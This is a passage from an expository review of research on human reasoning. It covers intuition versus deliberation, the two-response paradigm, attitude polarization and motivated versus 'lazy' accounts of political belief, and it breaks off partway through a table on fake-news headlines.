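Haidt points out that the usual evidence for the opposite view is ambiguous. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and concluded that the belief shaped the judgment. But the same correlation would appear if people disapproved of abortion first and adopted the belief to support their disapproval.

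Haidt and two colleagues therefore asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually still called the acts wrong. Their feelings about witnessing an act predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. This is also only a correlation, and the stories were unusual because the researchers had designed them to rule out harm, one of the most common moral reasons. Someone who believes that people owe respect to a flag has a reason to object even if nobody suffers. (Haidt also relies on "moral dumbfounding", in which people keep a verdict after running out of reasons for it.)

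Haidt allows that private thought can sometimes change a moral judgment. People may reason their way to a different answer, mainly when their intuition is weak and they have mental capacity to spare. They may also imagine themselves in someone else's position and so gain a new intuition that competes with the old one. Haidt thinks both are rare, except perhaps among philosophers. He expects moral reasoning to have more influence between people, when one person's arguments trigger new intuitions in another. He presents his model as a plausible alternative to theories that put reasoning first, but does not claim that people ought to trust their moral intuitions.

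### Arguing with others

Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments and to evaluate other people's. People depend on what others tell them but risk being misled, and a speaker can overcome a listener's distrust by giving reasons that the listener can check.

The theory predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments, because a speaker who wants to convince someone needs arguments for her own side. It also predicts that people will be fairer when they evaluate arguments, because a listener benefits from telling good ones from bad ones. The speaker's bias is useful among people who disagree but want the truth, because each person can make the best case for one answer and leave the others to find its flaws, but someone thinking alone has nobody else to find them.

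Unlike Kunda's account, this theory doesn't require anyone to want a particular conclusion. It could therefore explain why some people still said that the ball costs 10 cents after being told that it doesn't. They may have defended the answer simply because it was their own.

Some evidence that producing arguments differs from evaluating them comes from a task in which people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. They learn that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule, then propose other sets to test their guesses. Someone who suspects "even numbers in ascending order" might try 8, 10, 12, although 1, 2, 3 could prove the guess wrong. Even when experimenters told people to try to refute their own guesses, fewer than one in ten managed it. More people seem to try when the guess comes from someone else.

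Jonathan Evans, who defends the corrective view, agrees in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011) that people often construct arguments for intuitive answers and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he thinks reasoning later came to support reflective thinking and important decisions. If so, we can infer little from its origin about how well people reason alone today.

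The three theories make different predictions about solitary thought:

| Theory | Source of the bias | What longer solitary thought should do |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning (Kunda) | A wish for a particular conclusion | Help people who want the truth and know a suitable method, but help others build a case for what they want to believe |
| Social intuitionist model (Haidt) | An immediate moral verdict | Add reasons but seldom change the verdict |
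| Argumentative theory (Mercier and Sperber) | Having an opinion to defend | Strengthen the opinion, even if the person has no stake in it |

### Thinking alone and extreme opinions

Abraham Tesser's experiments in the 1970s are some of the best-known evidence that thinking alone strengthens opinions. Sadler and Tesser (1973) played participants a recording of someone who sounded either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Some participants then thought about the person, while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the person gave more extreme opinions, both favorable and unfavorable, an effect called attitude polarization. Tesser and Conlee (1975) found that opinions became steadily more extreme as thinking time increased from 30 seconds to three minutes.

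Tesser and Cowan (1975) suggested in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change* that people think of more facts or impressions that fit their first reaction. Their 64 participants judged imaginary people described by either four or eight adjectives. Thinking made opinions clearly more extreme than distraction did when there were four adjectives but not when there were eight, perhaps because a short description leaves more for people to fill in.

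An opinion can become more extreme without becoming less accurate. In the evidence-accumulation model described earlier, the total also moves further from zero over time, which makes the answer more accurate if the evidence points the right way. A person who remembers more good reasons to dislike someone should dislike them more. Tesser's experiments had no standard for how much people should like the person on the recording, so they can't show that thinking made judgments less accurate. But Tesser also found that opinions polarized much less when the object was present while people thought about it, which suggests that some of the thoughts they added in its absence didn't fit the facts.

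Thinking may also polarize opinions without producing any new arguments. Brauer (1995) describes an experiment in which participants' attitudes to political issues became more extreme the more often they stated them. People who spend three minutes thinking about someone they dislike may spend much of that time repeating that judgment to themselves. When later experimenters asked people to write essays, though, the change in people's attitudes correlated with the number and direction of their arguments. Arguments probably contribute to polarization, although people whose attitudes had already become more extreme might also write more arguments.

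### Judging mixed evidence

People may also become more extreme when they read evidence on both sides. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested this with 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read two supposed studies, one that seemed to show that the death penalty deters crime and one that seemed to show it doesn't. The methods were almost identical, but students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, a pattern called biased assimilation. Students also reported changes in their beliefs that matched these ratings, so the two sides ended up further apart.

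An invented example shows how the same evidence can have this effect. Suppose one person is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime and another is 10% sure. If both studies are equally informative, they should cancel out. But suppose each person finds flaws in the study they disagree with, so it shifts their odds by a factor of only 1.5, while the study they agree with shifts them by a factor of 4. The supporter's odds rise from 9 to 9 × 4/1.5 = 24, or a probability of 96%. By the same calculation, the opponent's probability falls from 10% to 4%.

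It is reasonable for someone with good grounds for a belief to suspect an error in a study that contradicts it. But becoming more confident in the belief because the study then looks weak is a mistake, since it counts the original grounds twice. Edwards and Smith found in 1996 that people often spend longer on arguments they disagree with and use most of that time to look for counterarguments. Longer deliberation can therefore mean more time spent looking for flaws in the opposing side.

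Later research supports the finding of biased ratings better than the finding of polarization. Researchers ran four further studies on capital punishment and affirmative action, and again found substantial biased assimilation. Participants said their attitudes to capital punishment had become more extreme, but the researchers found no polarization when they compared attitudes before and after. On affirmative action, participants didn't report becoming more extreme. People may say a debate has strengthened their view when they have only enjoyed criticising the other side.

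*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) adds that earlier work had combined people who moved from a moderate opinion to an extreme one with people who moved from neutral to moderate. Only the first change counts as genuine polarization, which the paper found to be real but infrequent. Reading mixed evidence therefore doesn't usually make people's opinions extreme, even though they judge it unfairly.

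### Discussion compared with solitary thought

The argumentative theory also predicts that people reason better in discussion with others who disagree. Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, the card puzzle that only 14% of Rubinstein's slowest respondents solved. In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

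People tend to choose E and 4, apparently because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers. When Evans changed the rule to say that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, people still chose E and 4, which was now correct. Mercier and Sperber cite several studies in which people used reasoning to justify their selection instead of checking it.

About 10% of people solve the original puzzle alone. In group experiments, including one by David Moshman and Molly Geil in 1998, the success rate reached 80%.

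Mercier and Sperber argue that group members exchange arguments rather than simply copying one person who knows the answer and seems clever. In the transcripts they cite, most people change their minds only after someone has convinced them that they were wrong. It would also be hard to know whom to copy, since general intelligence correlates at only 0.33 with success on the task. And in many cases nobody starts with the right answer, but the members combine the correct parts of several wrong ones.

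If each person has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Even if every solver convinced the whole group, the success rate would be only about half the rate in the experiments. To reach 80% this way, about 28% of people would have to solve the puzzle alone. Unless the participants were unusually good at logic, discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that no member had at first.

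This is good evidence that discussion helps with such puzzles, but it doesn't show that reasoning evolved for argument. The corrective view can also explain it. Someone who asks "What about the 7?" helps the others notice a conflict they had missed, and may know the rule they lack. Discussion should also help most when people can recognise a correct answer once they hear the argument for it. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that groups have had very mixed results on other tasks. When members already agree, they hear new arguments for their shared opinion and no criticism of those arguments, so the opinion tends to become stronger. Groups that start out divided often become less extreme.

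### Reasoning in 19 deliberative forums

Political questions rarely have an answer that everyone can recognise as correct. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) studied how people reasoned about such questions in 19 deliberative forums. Most of the forums brought together randomly selected citizens to discuss an issue with a facilitator. Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with about 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranked a few policies.

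The researchers wanted to know whether people's disagreements about policy matched their disagreements about the underlying facts and values. For each pair of participants, they calculated the correlation between the two people's ratings of the statements (*r*₁) and between their rankings of the policies (*r*₂). The pair's inconsistency is the distance from the point (*r*₁, *r*₂) to the line where the correlations are equal, or |*r*₁ − *r*₂|/√2. Two people with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 share most of their views on the issue but want different policies, so their inconsistency is 0.42. Two people whose correlations are both −0.3 disagree equally about the issue and the policies, so their inconsistency is zero. The researchers combined these distances into an index, with higher scores meaning greater consistency.

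The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, by an average of 0.113 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. In the most dramatic example, a citizens' jury on a disputed road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues think that misleading claims from environmental and development interests had kept people from seeing how much they agreed.

Longer forums did not produce larger gains, although the researchers had expected them to. The largest gains were associated with opening exercises that prepared participants to work together, such as agreeing on their own rules for discussion. But the researchers did not randomly assign forums to different lengths, so longer forums may have differed in other ways.

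The index is a coherence criterion in Hammond's sense, so a group could score well even if everyone in it was wrong about the rainforest. The analysis also covered only 387 of the 722 participants. More importantly for the argumentative theory, the forums gave people balanced information as well as discussion. In a Swedish study that supplied some of the data, two groups that deliberated improved and a control group did not, but the control group had only filled in the survey twice. To find out how much of the gain came from talking, researchers would need to compare forum participants with people who studied the same material alone for just as long.

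## How often deliberation changes a first answer

Most experiments can't show how often deliberation corrects a wrong first answer, because they record only one answer per question.

People who solve conflict problems tend to take longer than people who get them wrong, and Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that a two-second limit led to more errors. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, point out that neither result shows that people who solve these problems think of the wrong answer first. Someone who solves the bat-and-ball problem may have gone straight to the algebra without considering 10 cents. Frederick's respondents who crossed out 10 cents clearly corrected themselves, but he didn't report how many did so. To find out how common such corrections are, researchers need to record people's first answers before they have time to think.

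### The two-response paradigm

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and her colleagues asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then showed them the same problem again and let them think for as long as they liked. People spent little time on the second look and hardly ever changed their answer.

However, nothing stopped these participants from deliberating before their first answer. Thompson and her colleagues asked them to confirm that this answer was the first thing they had thought of, but people may not know which of their thoughts came first. A deadline would help, but the usual reasoning problems take a while to read. In pilot tests, researchers had to allow 12 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to deliberate.

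Bence Bago and Wim De Neys therefore used very short problems. In one, a study has 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and one participant, "Person L", is funny. Is Person L more likely to be a clown or an accountant? The description suggests a clown, but the researchers scored "accountant" as correct because there are far more accountants. Other problems were syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. From "all flowers need water" and "roses need water", it doesn't follow that roses are flowers, but people are tempted to accept the conclusion because it is true. The tempting answer was wrong in half the problems of each kind, called conflict problems, and correct in the other half.

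The researchers set the deadline by asking a separate group to read the problems and click on any answer without trying to solve them. This took just under three seconds on average, so they allowed three seconds for the first answer. In the most restrictive version, participants saw a pattern of four dots for two seconds and had to remember it. The first two sentences of the problem then appeared one at a time, for two seconds each. The three seconds began when the last sentence and the question appeared. After answering, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the problem again, gave a final answer without a time limit, and rated their confidence again.

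Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with 419 people in total. In the first, they only told people to answer quickly. The second added the deadline, the third used the dots without a deadline, and the fourth used both the dots and the deadline. The table gives the averages for conflict problems across all four experiments.

| First and final answers | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
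| Correct twice | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong twice | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| **Net gain in correct answers** | **6.9 points** | **2.4 points** |
| **Share of correct final answers that were already correct at first** | **74.8%** | **87.6%** |

The net gain is the share of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong. The last row shows the percentage of correct final answers that were already correct at first. For the base-rate problems, this is 30/(30 + 10.1) = 74.8%.

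### What the figures show about longer thought

People rarely changed their first answers, and they weren't much more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. On the base-rate problems, they corrected 15% of their wrong first answers (10.1 of 66.8) and abandoned 10% of their right ones (3.2 of 33.2). On the syllogisms, they corrected 11% and abandoned 8%.

The experiments don't show how much people would gain from thinking for a long time. Participants chose how long to spend on the second look, and online workers who earn 30 or 50 cents for 16 problems have little reason to linger. In the fourth experiment, they also had to remember the dots until they had given their final answer, which presumably hampered their deliberation. The 74.8% figure doesn't measure how useful deliberation is either, because it would be high if people had excellent intuitions or if they hardly reconsidered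 their answers.

The net gain is also measured from a hurried answer, so part of it may only undo the effects of haste. Isler and Yilmaz included two versions of the two-response paradigm in their comparison of methods. People gave more tempting wrong answers than the control group at first, but about as many in their final answers. In one version, their final answers still contained more stray errors than the control group's. In Lawson and colleagues' experiment, too, second answers only matched the control group's. Reconsidering a question therefore seems to bring people up to their normal level but no higher.

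### Correct intuitions and conflict detection

Bago and De Neys were more interested in the correct first answers than in the small number of corrections. In these experiments, most people who ended up with the right answer to a conflict problem had it from the start, whereas a simple default-interventionist model implies that they would usually have started with the wrong one.

Some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, since there were only two options. If everyone either guessed or followed the tempting answer, only guessers would get conflict problems right or the other problems wrong, so the share of right answers to conflict problems would equal the share of wrong answers to the others. On the base-rate problems, 33% of first answers to conflict problems were right, while only about 8% of first answers to the other problems were wrong. On the syllogisms, the figures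 were 46% and 23%. Guessing could therefore account for about a quarter of the correct first answers to the base-rate conflict problems and half of those to the conflict syllogisms.

People who gave a wrong answer often seemed to sense that something was off, which psychologists call conflict detection. Earlier studies had found that people who get a conflict problem wrong take longer and feel less confident than people who answer a similar problem without a conflict. Bago and De Neys found lower confidence in the first, hurried answers too. On base-rate problems, people who were wrong both times were about 6 points less confident in their first answer than people who solved a problem without a conflict. For syllogisms, the difference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.07). People who changed from a right answer to a wrong one were 21 to 25 points less confident in their first answer.

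Other experiments suggest that people respond to logic even when nobody has asked them to reason. Dries Trippas and his colleagues asked people how much they liked the conclusion of an argument, or how bright it looked on the screen. People gave higher ratings to conclusions that followed logically from the premises. They presumably found these conclusions easier to process and mistook the ease for liking or brightness.

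To explain these results, Bago and De Neys propose that a conflict problem prompts two intuitions at once, one based on a stereotype or belief and one based on a familiar logical principle. People give the stronger one as their first answer. The closer the two are in strength, the less confident people feel and the more likely they are to change their minds. In the researchers' invented units, someone with a logical intuition of strength 4 and a stereotype of strength 1 will give the right answer both at first and after deliberation. With a logical intuition of 1 and a stereotype of 4, both answers will be wrong. With a logical intuition of 2 and a stereotype of 3, the first answer will be wrong, but the person may well correct it. The model fits the data, but Bago and De Neys proposed it after seeing them, and they accept that it needs further tests.

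"Logical intuition" may also overstate what happens in the base-rate task. The numbers appear last, next to the question, and the bigger group is always the right answer, so someone who just picks it would answer quickly and correctly without knowing anything about probability. Bago and De Neys do say that the fast answer comes from a more superficial process than the slow one, and that people probably couldn't intuit a syllogism's conclusion if they had to produce it themselves.

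De Neys has since used these findings to criticize dual-process theories more broadly. He objects to what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain kinds of answer. Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how people know when to start deliberating. If intuition supplied only the wrong answer, a person would have nothing to compare it with until she had already deliberated. Two competing intuitions could prompt her to deliberate because they conflict.

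De Neys doesn't reject the distinction between intuition and deliberation. He and Bago even say their findings are compatible with the default-interventionist model if its defenders accept that the intuitive first stage can include some elementary logic. The dispute is then mainly about how often intuition gets hard problems right.

### Deliberation before the first answer

Participants might have deliberated a little before their first answer, despite the deadline and the dots. De Neys and Raoelison acknowledge that no established time limit or memory load guarantees pure intuition. Three seconds was roughly the average reading time, so fast readers had some time left to think. With the syllogisms, people could also think about the premises for a few seconds before the conclusion appeared and the clock started.

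Bago and De Neys reply that tighter restrictions should then have reduced the number of correct first answers. Instead, the share of base-rate conflict problems that people got right both times was 27% with instructions alone and 33% with both the deadline and the dots. For syllogisms, it rose from 35% to 50%. This is a good reply, but they recruited people separately for each experiment, so the groups may have differed in ability. They also dropped answers when people missed the deadline or misremembered the dot pattern, which removed 17% of the data in the fourth experiment. If people mostly failed these checks on problems they found hard, the remaining answers would overstate their accuracy.

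In Isler and Yilmaz's randomized experiment, memory load lowered scores only slightly. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where deadlines and loads reduce the number of analytical answers only a little. So deliberation probably contributes to some correct first answers without explaining most of them, at least on short problems with two options.

### Evidence from the bat-and-ball problem

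The bat-and-ball problem is a harder test, because people must come up with an answer instead of choosing between a clown and an accountant. Bago and De Neys also applied the two-response paradigm to this problem in the seven studies of *The Smart System 1* (2019), where they again argue that correct answers are often intuitive.

Meyer and Frederick (2023) reassess this evidence in an appendix. According to Byrd's summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, they accept that some people solve the problem without reflection but doubt that most correct answers arise this way. The two sides also disagree about how people who don't reflect reach the right answer. When Byrd and his colleagues asked people to think aloud during reflection tests, between about 20% and 80% of correct answers came without signs of reflection, depending on the question. The bat-and-ball problem was at the high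 end, which supports Bago and De Neys. But people may not voice every step, and some will have seen this famous puzzle before and can quickly recall that the answer is 5 cents without any particular insight into the problem.

Meyer and Frederick found that the share of correct answers rose by 16 to 22 percentage points when people could revise their answer after a hint, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023). The gains in the 2017 experiments were much smaller, at 7 and 2 points, although the problems were different. Some people evidently could find the right answer but didn't look for it until something made them doubt their first one.

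*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* reports a similar result for an eight-question reflection test. People got an average of 2.7 questions right at first and 3.9 after learning which of their answers were wrong, so they corrected 23% of their errors (1.2 of 5.3). In the earlier formula for the corrective view, *n* is the share of people who notice a conflict and *r* is the share of those who can then find the right answer. Telling people that they are wrong should raise *n* to almost 1, so *r* was only about 0.23 on these questions, unless many people didn't bother to try again.

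Meyer and Frederick suspect that many people stick with the answer of 10 cents because they check it only approximately. If the bat costs $1.00 and the ball 10 cents, the total is right and the difference is 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. Someone who checks carelessly might therefore accept the answer, having deliberated a little without becoming more accurate.

These results support De Neys's claim that people rarely correct themselves, but they cast doubt on his more optimistic claim about intuition. If most people could sense the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem, we would expect fewer to keep the wrong one after a plain warning.

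### Deliberation as a delay

Even when people change from a wrong answer to a right one, they may not have worked out why the new answer is better. Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, propose that deliberation works partly by making people wait. The answer that comes to mind first, which they call the dominant response, loses strength if the person doesn't act on it. Alternatives that come to mind more slowly can then become as strong. If an experiment offers only two options and the dominant one is wrong, any loss of strength makes people more likely to choose the right one, which will look like better reasoning.

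In several experiments, three- and four-year-olds had to give responses such as "night" when they saw a picture of the sun. They made fewer errors if they had to wait a few seconds before responding. In a 2012 experiment, Andrew Simpson and his colleagues mildly distracted some of the children during the wait so that they couldn't use the time to work out the answer, and these children also made fewer errors.

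Martiny-Huenger and colleagues then ran three studies with 175 students in total. In one decision, students chose between keeping 4 hectares of a 20-hectare plot for certain and taking a 30% chance of keeping 16 hectares, otherwise getting nothing. The gamble is worth more on average (0.3 × 16 = 4.8 hectares). Some decisions described the outcomes as gains and others described them as losses, because people usually take more risks to avoid a loss. The researchers asked some students to memorise a plan to "think carefully" whenever they made a decision. Others memorised a plan to respond spontaneously or had no plan.

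| Study | Spontaneous plan | No plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 points | Not tested | 8 points |
| 2 | Not tested | 14 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 12 points | 6 points |

The table shows how much more often students took the gamble when the outcomes were described as losses. In all three studies, the wording affected careful thinkers less. But they did not make noticeably more use of each option's average value, which someone reasoning better should do. Martiny-Huenger and colleagues argue that deliberation weakened the dominant response to the word "lose" without improving the students' calculations.

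One result from the second study doesn't fit this explanation well. Students with the careful plan took 8.46 seconds per decision, the same as those with no plan, yet the wording affected them less. If they took no extra time, a delay can't explain the difference. The researchers advise caution about this study because its response times look unusual. Some careful thinkers may also have realised that losing 16 hectares out of 20 is the same as keeping 4, which would be a genuine correction.

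The idea still helps interpret the two-response results. Suppose that people on the base-rate problems had changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, 9.6%. They would still have changed 6.4% of all answers from wrong to right (0.096 × 66.8) and only 3.2% from right to wrong, because more of their first answers were wrong. Almost half of the actual net gain of 6.9 points could therefore come from changes unrelated to which answer was correct. The same process would lower accuracy on a task where most first answers are right. Martiny-Huenger and colleagues give this explanation for Wilson's poster study, in which a student's immediate liking for a picture was probably a good guide to what she would enjoy.

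They also question whether the two-response paradigm can show how deliberation works. Once people have given an answer, they may tend to keep it, whatever it was. A low rate of change might then show only that people are reluctant to switch. These researchers suggest randomly assigning people to a short or a long period of rethinking, and expect more switching after the long one. This would be a better test of the effect of longer thought than comparing first and final answers.

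### Semantic illusions

Reluctance to switch doesn't seem to be a serious problem in at least one recent study. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked trivia questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people say two, although the man in the story was Noah. Psychologists call this error a semantic illusion. The correct response was that the question can't be answered in this form.

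In the first experiment, 100 Americans answered 20 questions, half of which contained a false detail. They answered each question first within five seconds while remembering a pattern, then again with unlimited time. A separate group of 50 people answered each question only once, at their own pace, and was right 63.9% of the time across all questions. The two-response group's final answers were right 64.9% of the time, so giving a quick answer first didn't seem to make final answers less accurate.

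On the questions with a false detail, people were right both times in 19.2% of cases, wrong both times in 62.9%, wrong and then right in 16.7%, and right and then wrong in 1.2%. The net gain was 15.5 points, more than twice the gain on the base-rate problems. About 53% of the correct final answers were already correct at first (19.2/35.9). Deliberation therefore corrected errors much more often than in the 2017 experiments, and people rarely abandoned a correct first answer. This may be because people can be certain of the mistake once they notice it. Almost everyone knows that the Ark was Noah's, but someone weighing a description of a funny person against the base rates may remain unsure which matters more.

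The study also gives some support to the idea of correct intuitions. People who fell for the illusion were less confident than they were on normal questions, even in their hurried answers. They also tended to do better when the false name was less similar to the true one, as with Goliath instead of Moses. But the five-second limit was fairly long. The researchers chose it because a quarter of the correct answers in the untimed group came within that time, and some of those answers may have involved deliberation.

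Researchers have since used two-response designs to study how people reason about climate change (*Reasoning about climate change*), news and moral dilemmas. They have also used them to test whether training can improve first answers (*Adieu Bias*).

### Other uses of deliberation

Bago and De Neys think that people probably still need deliberation to explain why a correct first answer is right. They compare this with memory, where a person may recognise a name from a list without being able to recall it unaided. Similarly, someone may sense that the numbers matter more than the description of Person L without being able to say why.

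Explanations are useful for convincing other people. In the group experiments with the Wason selection task, a member with only a hunch would have had no argument to offer. But participants in the 2017 experiments didn't have to explain their answers, so those experiments provide no direct evidence that deliberation helps people produce convincing explanations. People can also find reasons for a wrong hunch. Participants who were wrong twice were very confident in their final answers, as were those who were right twice, so confidence after a second look was a poor guide to accuracy.

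Deliberation may also improve later intuitions. In *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 100 versions of the problem using the two-response paradigm. Some people learned to avoid the error, and the improvement lasted. It was as likely to begin with an immediate insight as with careful deliberation. A study that records only a person's latest answers would miss this benefit of deliberation, because someone who once had to work out the answer may now get it right immediately.

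## Whether reflection corrects or entrenches political beliefs

People often want a particular political claim to be true, whereas they have no stake in whether Person L in a puzzle is a clown or an accountant. Psychologists disagree about whether deliberation on political questions corrects errors, as it sometimes does on puzzles, or helps people defend their own side.

### The lazy and motivated accounts

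According to the lazy account, people believe political falsehoods mainly because they don't stop to think. For example, someone who scrolls past an invented headline saying that a senator wants to ban Christmas trees may accept it at a glance, but a few seconds of thought would probably make her doubt it. If this account is right, thinking should make people more accurate whether or not the truth suits their party.

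The legal scholar Dan Kahan is the best-known defender of the motivated account, which builds on Kunda's theory that people reason toward conclusions they want. Kahan argues that good reasoners are especially good at finding support for their own side. If so, deliberation should widen the partisan gap, the difference between how people treat information that suits their side and information that doesn't.

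Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why a sensible person might reason this way. One voter's beliefs about climate change have no noticeable effect on the climate, but she could lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with them. She is better off agreeing, even though everyone suffers if all voters do the same. Kahan and colleagues think this pressure is rare, because few factual questions become symbols of loyalty to a group. For example, Americans don't split into opposing groups over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

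### The motivated numeracy experiment

To test the motivated account, Kahan and colleagues measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw a table of results from a fictional study. Some read about a skin cream for rashes, and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task with these numbers:

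| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without it (84%), so the cities with gun control did better. The usual shortcuts are to compare the 223 with the 107, or with the 75 cities with gun control where crime did not rise. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would wrongly suggest that gun control goes with rising crime. For other participants, they swapped the column headings, which made the opposite conclusion correct.

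Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. The researchers used a regression model to compare people whose politics matched the correct answer about guns with people whose politics matched the wrong one. The first group was more likely to answer correctly, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy. Politics made no meaningful difference to how well people read the skin cream table.

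This result, which Kahan and colleagues call motivated numeracy, became the best-known evidence for the motivated account. But the original estimate was imprecise. The partisan gap grew by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true increase could have been as small as 4 points.

The result also isn't direct evidence that deliberation entrenches beliefs. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people try a shortcut first and stop if they like the answer. Otherwise they do the division and discover that the shortcut was wrong. Less numerate people are less likely to discover this, however much they dislike the answer. On this explanation, numerate people who misread the table stopped thinking too early, and they might have reached the unwelcome answer if they had been made to work through the numbers.

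### Attempts to replicate the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to find a larger partisan gap among numerate people. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure in a 2017 study of a method for reducing bias. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's blog, disputed their claim and questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

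Kahan and Peters had suggested that some replications failed because their samples were small and didn't represent typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore preregistered a test with 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a nationally representative US panel. One of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was representative enough. Participants read a table that presented the original study's numbers as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

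Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but this gap was no larger among more numerate people. Accuracy rose with numeracy at almost the same rate whether the right answer was welcome or unwelcome (the regression slopes were 0.111 and 0.110).

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was the reverse of Kahan's. The gap was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. But only about 470 people saw that topic, and the reversal could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Taxation came closest to the original pattern, but that result was also inconclusive (p = 0.069). The combined result for all five topics is much stronger evidence against motivated numeracy than any single topic's result.

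*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* also reports a partisan gap that did not depend on numeracy. The gap does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which had 1,114 participants, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, although the parties had fought bitterly over all three.

### The objection from prior beliefs

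Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand objected in 2021 that even if numerate people did show a larger gap, they might have no motive to defend their party. Two people who both want the truth can read the same evidence differently because they started with different beliefs, and good reasoners might rely more on what they already believe.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same data even when neither is trying to protect their political beliefs. Suppose a liberal expects 80% of studies on gun bans to find that crime fell. She quickly reads a table from one study and thinks it shows a rise, but she knows she reads such tables correctly only 70% of the time. The odds that the table really shows a fall are 0.8/0.2 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, or a probability of 63%, so she should suspect that she misread it and answer that crime fell. A conservative who expects only 20% of studies to find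 a fall, and who also thinks the table shows a rise and is equally accurate, should be 90% confident that it does.

The same reasoning could produce a larger gap among numerate people if they also have firmer beliefs, perhaps because they follow politics more closely. A liberal who reads tables correctly 85% of the time but expects 95% of studies to find a fall should still be 77% confident that the table shows a fall after reading it as a rise. She has more reason than the first liberal to distrust her reading, even though she is better with numbers.

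Kahan's experiment can't rule this out. Random assignment meant that people on both sides saw both versions of the table, but liberals and conservatives already had different beliefs about guns. The skin cream version doesn't help separate motives from beliefs either, because people had no strong beliefs about an imaginary cream.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political loyalty from that of prior beliefs by controlling for what participants already believed about each topic. This reduced the effect of political alignment only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, while alignment with prior beliefs had an additional effect of about 6 points. Loyalty to a side may therefore have some influence of its own. But survey questions measure beliefs roughly, and any part of a belief they miss can look like an effect of political identity.

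### Reflection and fake news

The main evidence for the lazy account comes from studies of news headlines. In *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019), 3,446 online workers took the Cognitive Reflection Test and judged whether real and fake headlines were accurate. Those who scored higher were less likely to believe fake headlines and better at telling them from real ones, even when the headlines suited their politics.

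Pennycook and Rand also looked at each headline separately and found that high scorers were more sceptical than low scorers of implausible headlines but more willing to believe plausible ones. This pattern did not vary with how well a headline suited someone's politics, although it should have if reflective people were using their ability to defend their party.

These are correlations, though. People who score well on reflection tests may also know more about politics or recognise more news outlets, and this knowledge could help them even when they judge quickly.

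In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) varied how much people could deliberate. They asked 1,012 Americans to judge whether each of 16 headlines from social media was accurate. Half the headlines were true and half false, and half of each kind favoured Democrats and half Republicans. About 600 participants judged each headline twice. They made the first judgment within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, and the second without either constraint. The rest answered once, at their own pace.

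The two accounts make different predictions for three of the four kinds of headline:

| Headline | Lazy account: effect of thinking | Motivated account: effect of thinking | Result on second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, suits own side | Less belief | More belief | Less belief |
| False, suits other side | Less belief | Less belief | Less belief |
| True, suits own side | No change | More belief | No clear change |
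| True, suits other side | No change | Less belief | No clear change |

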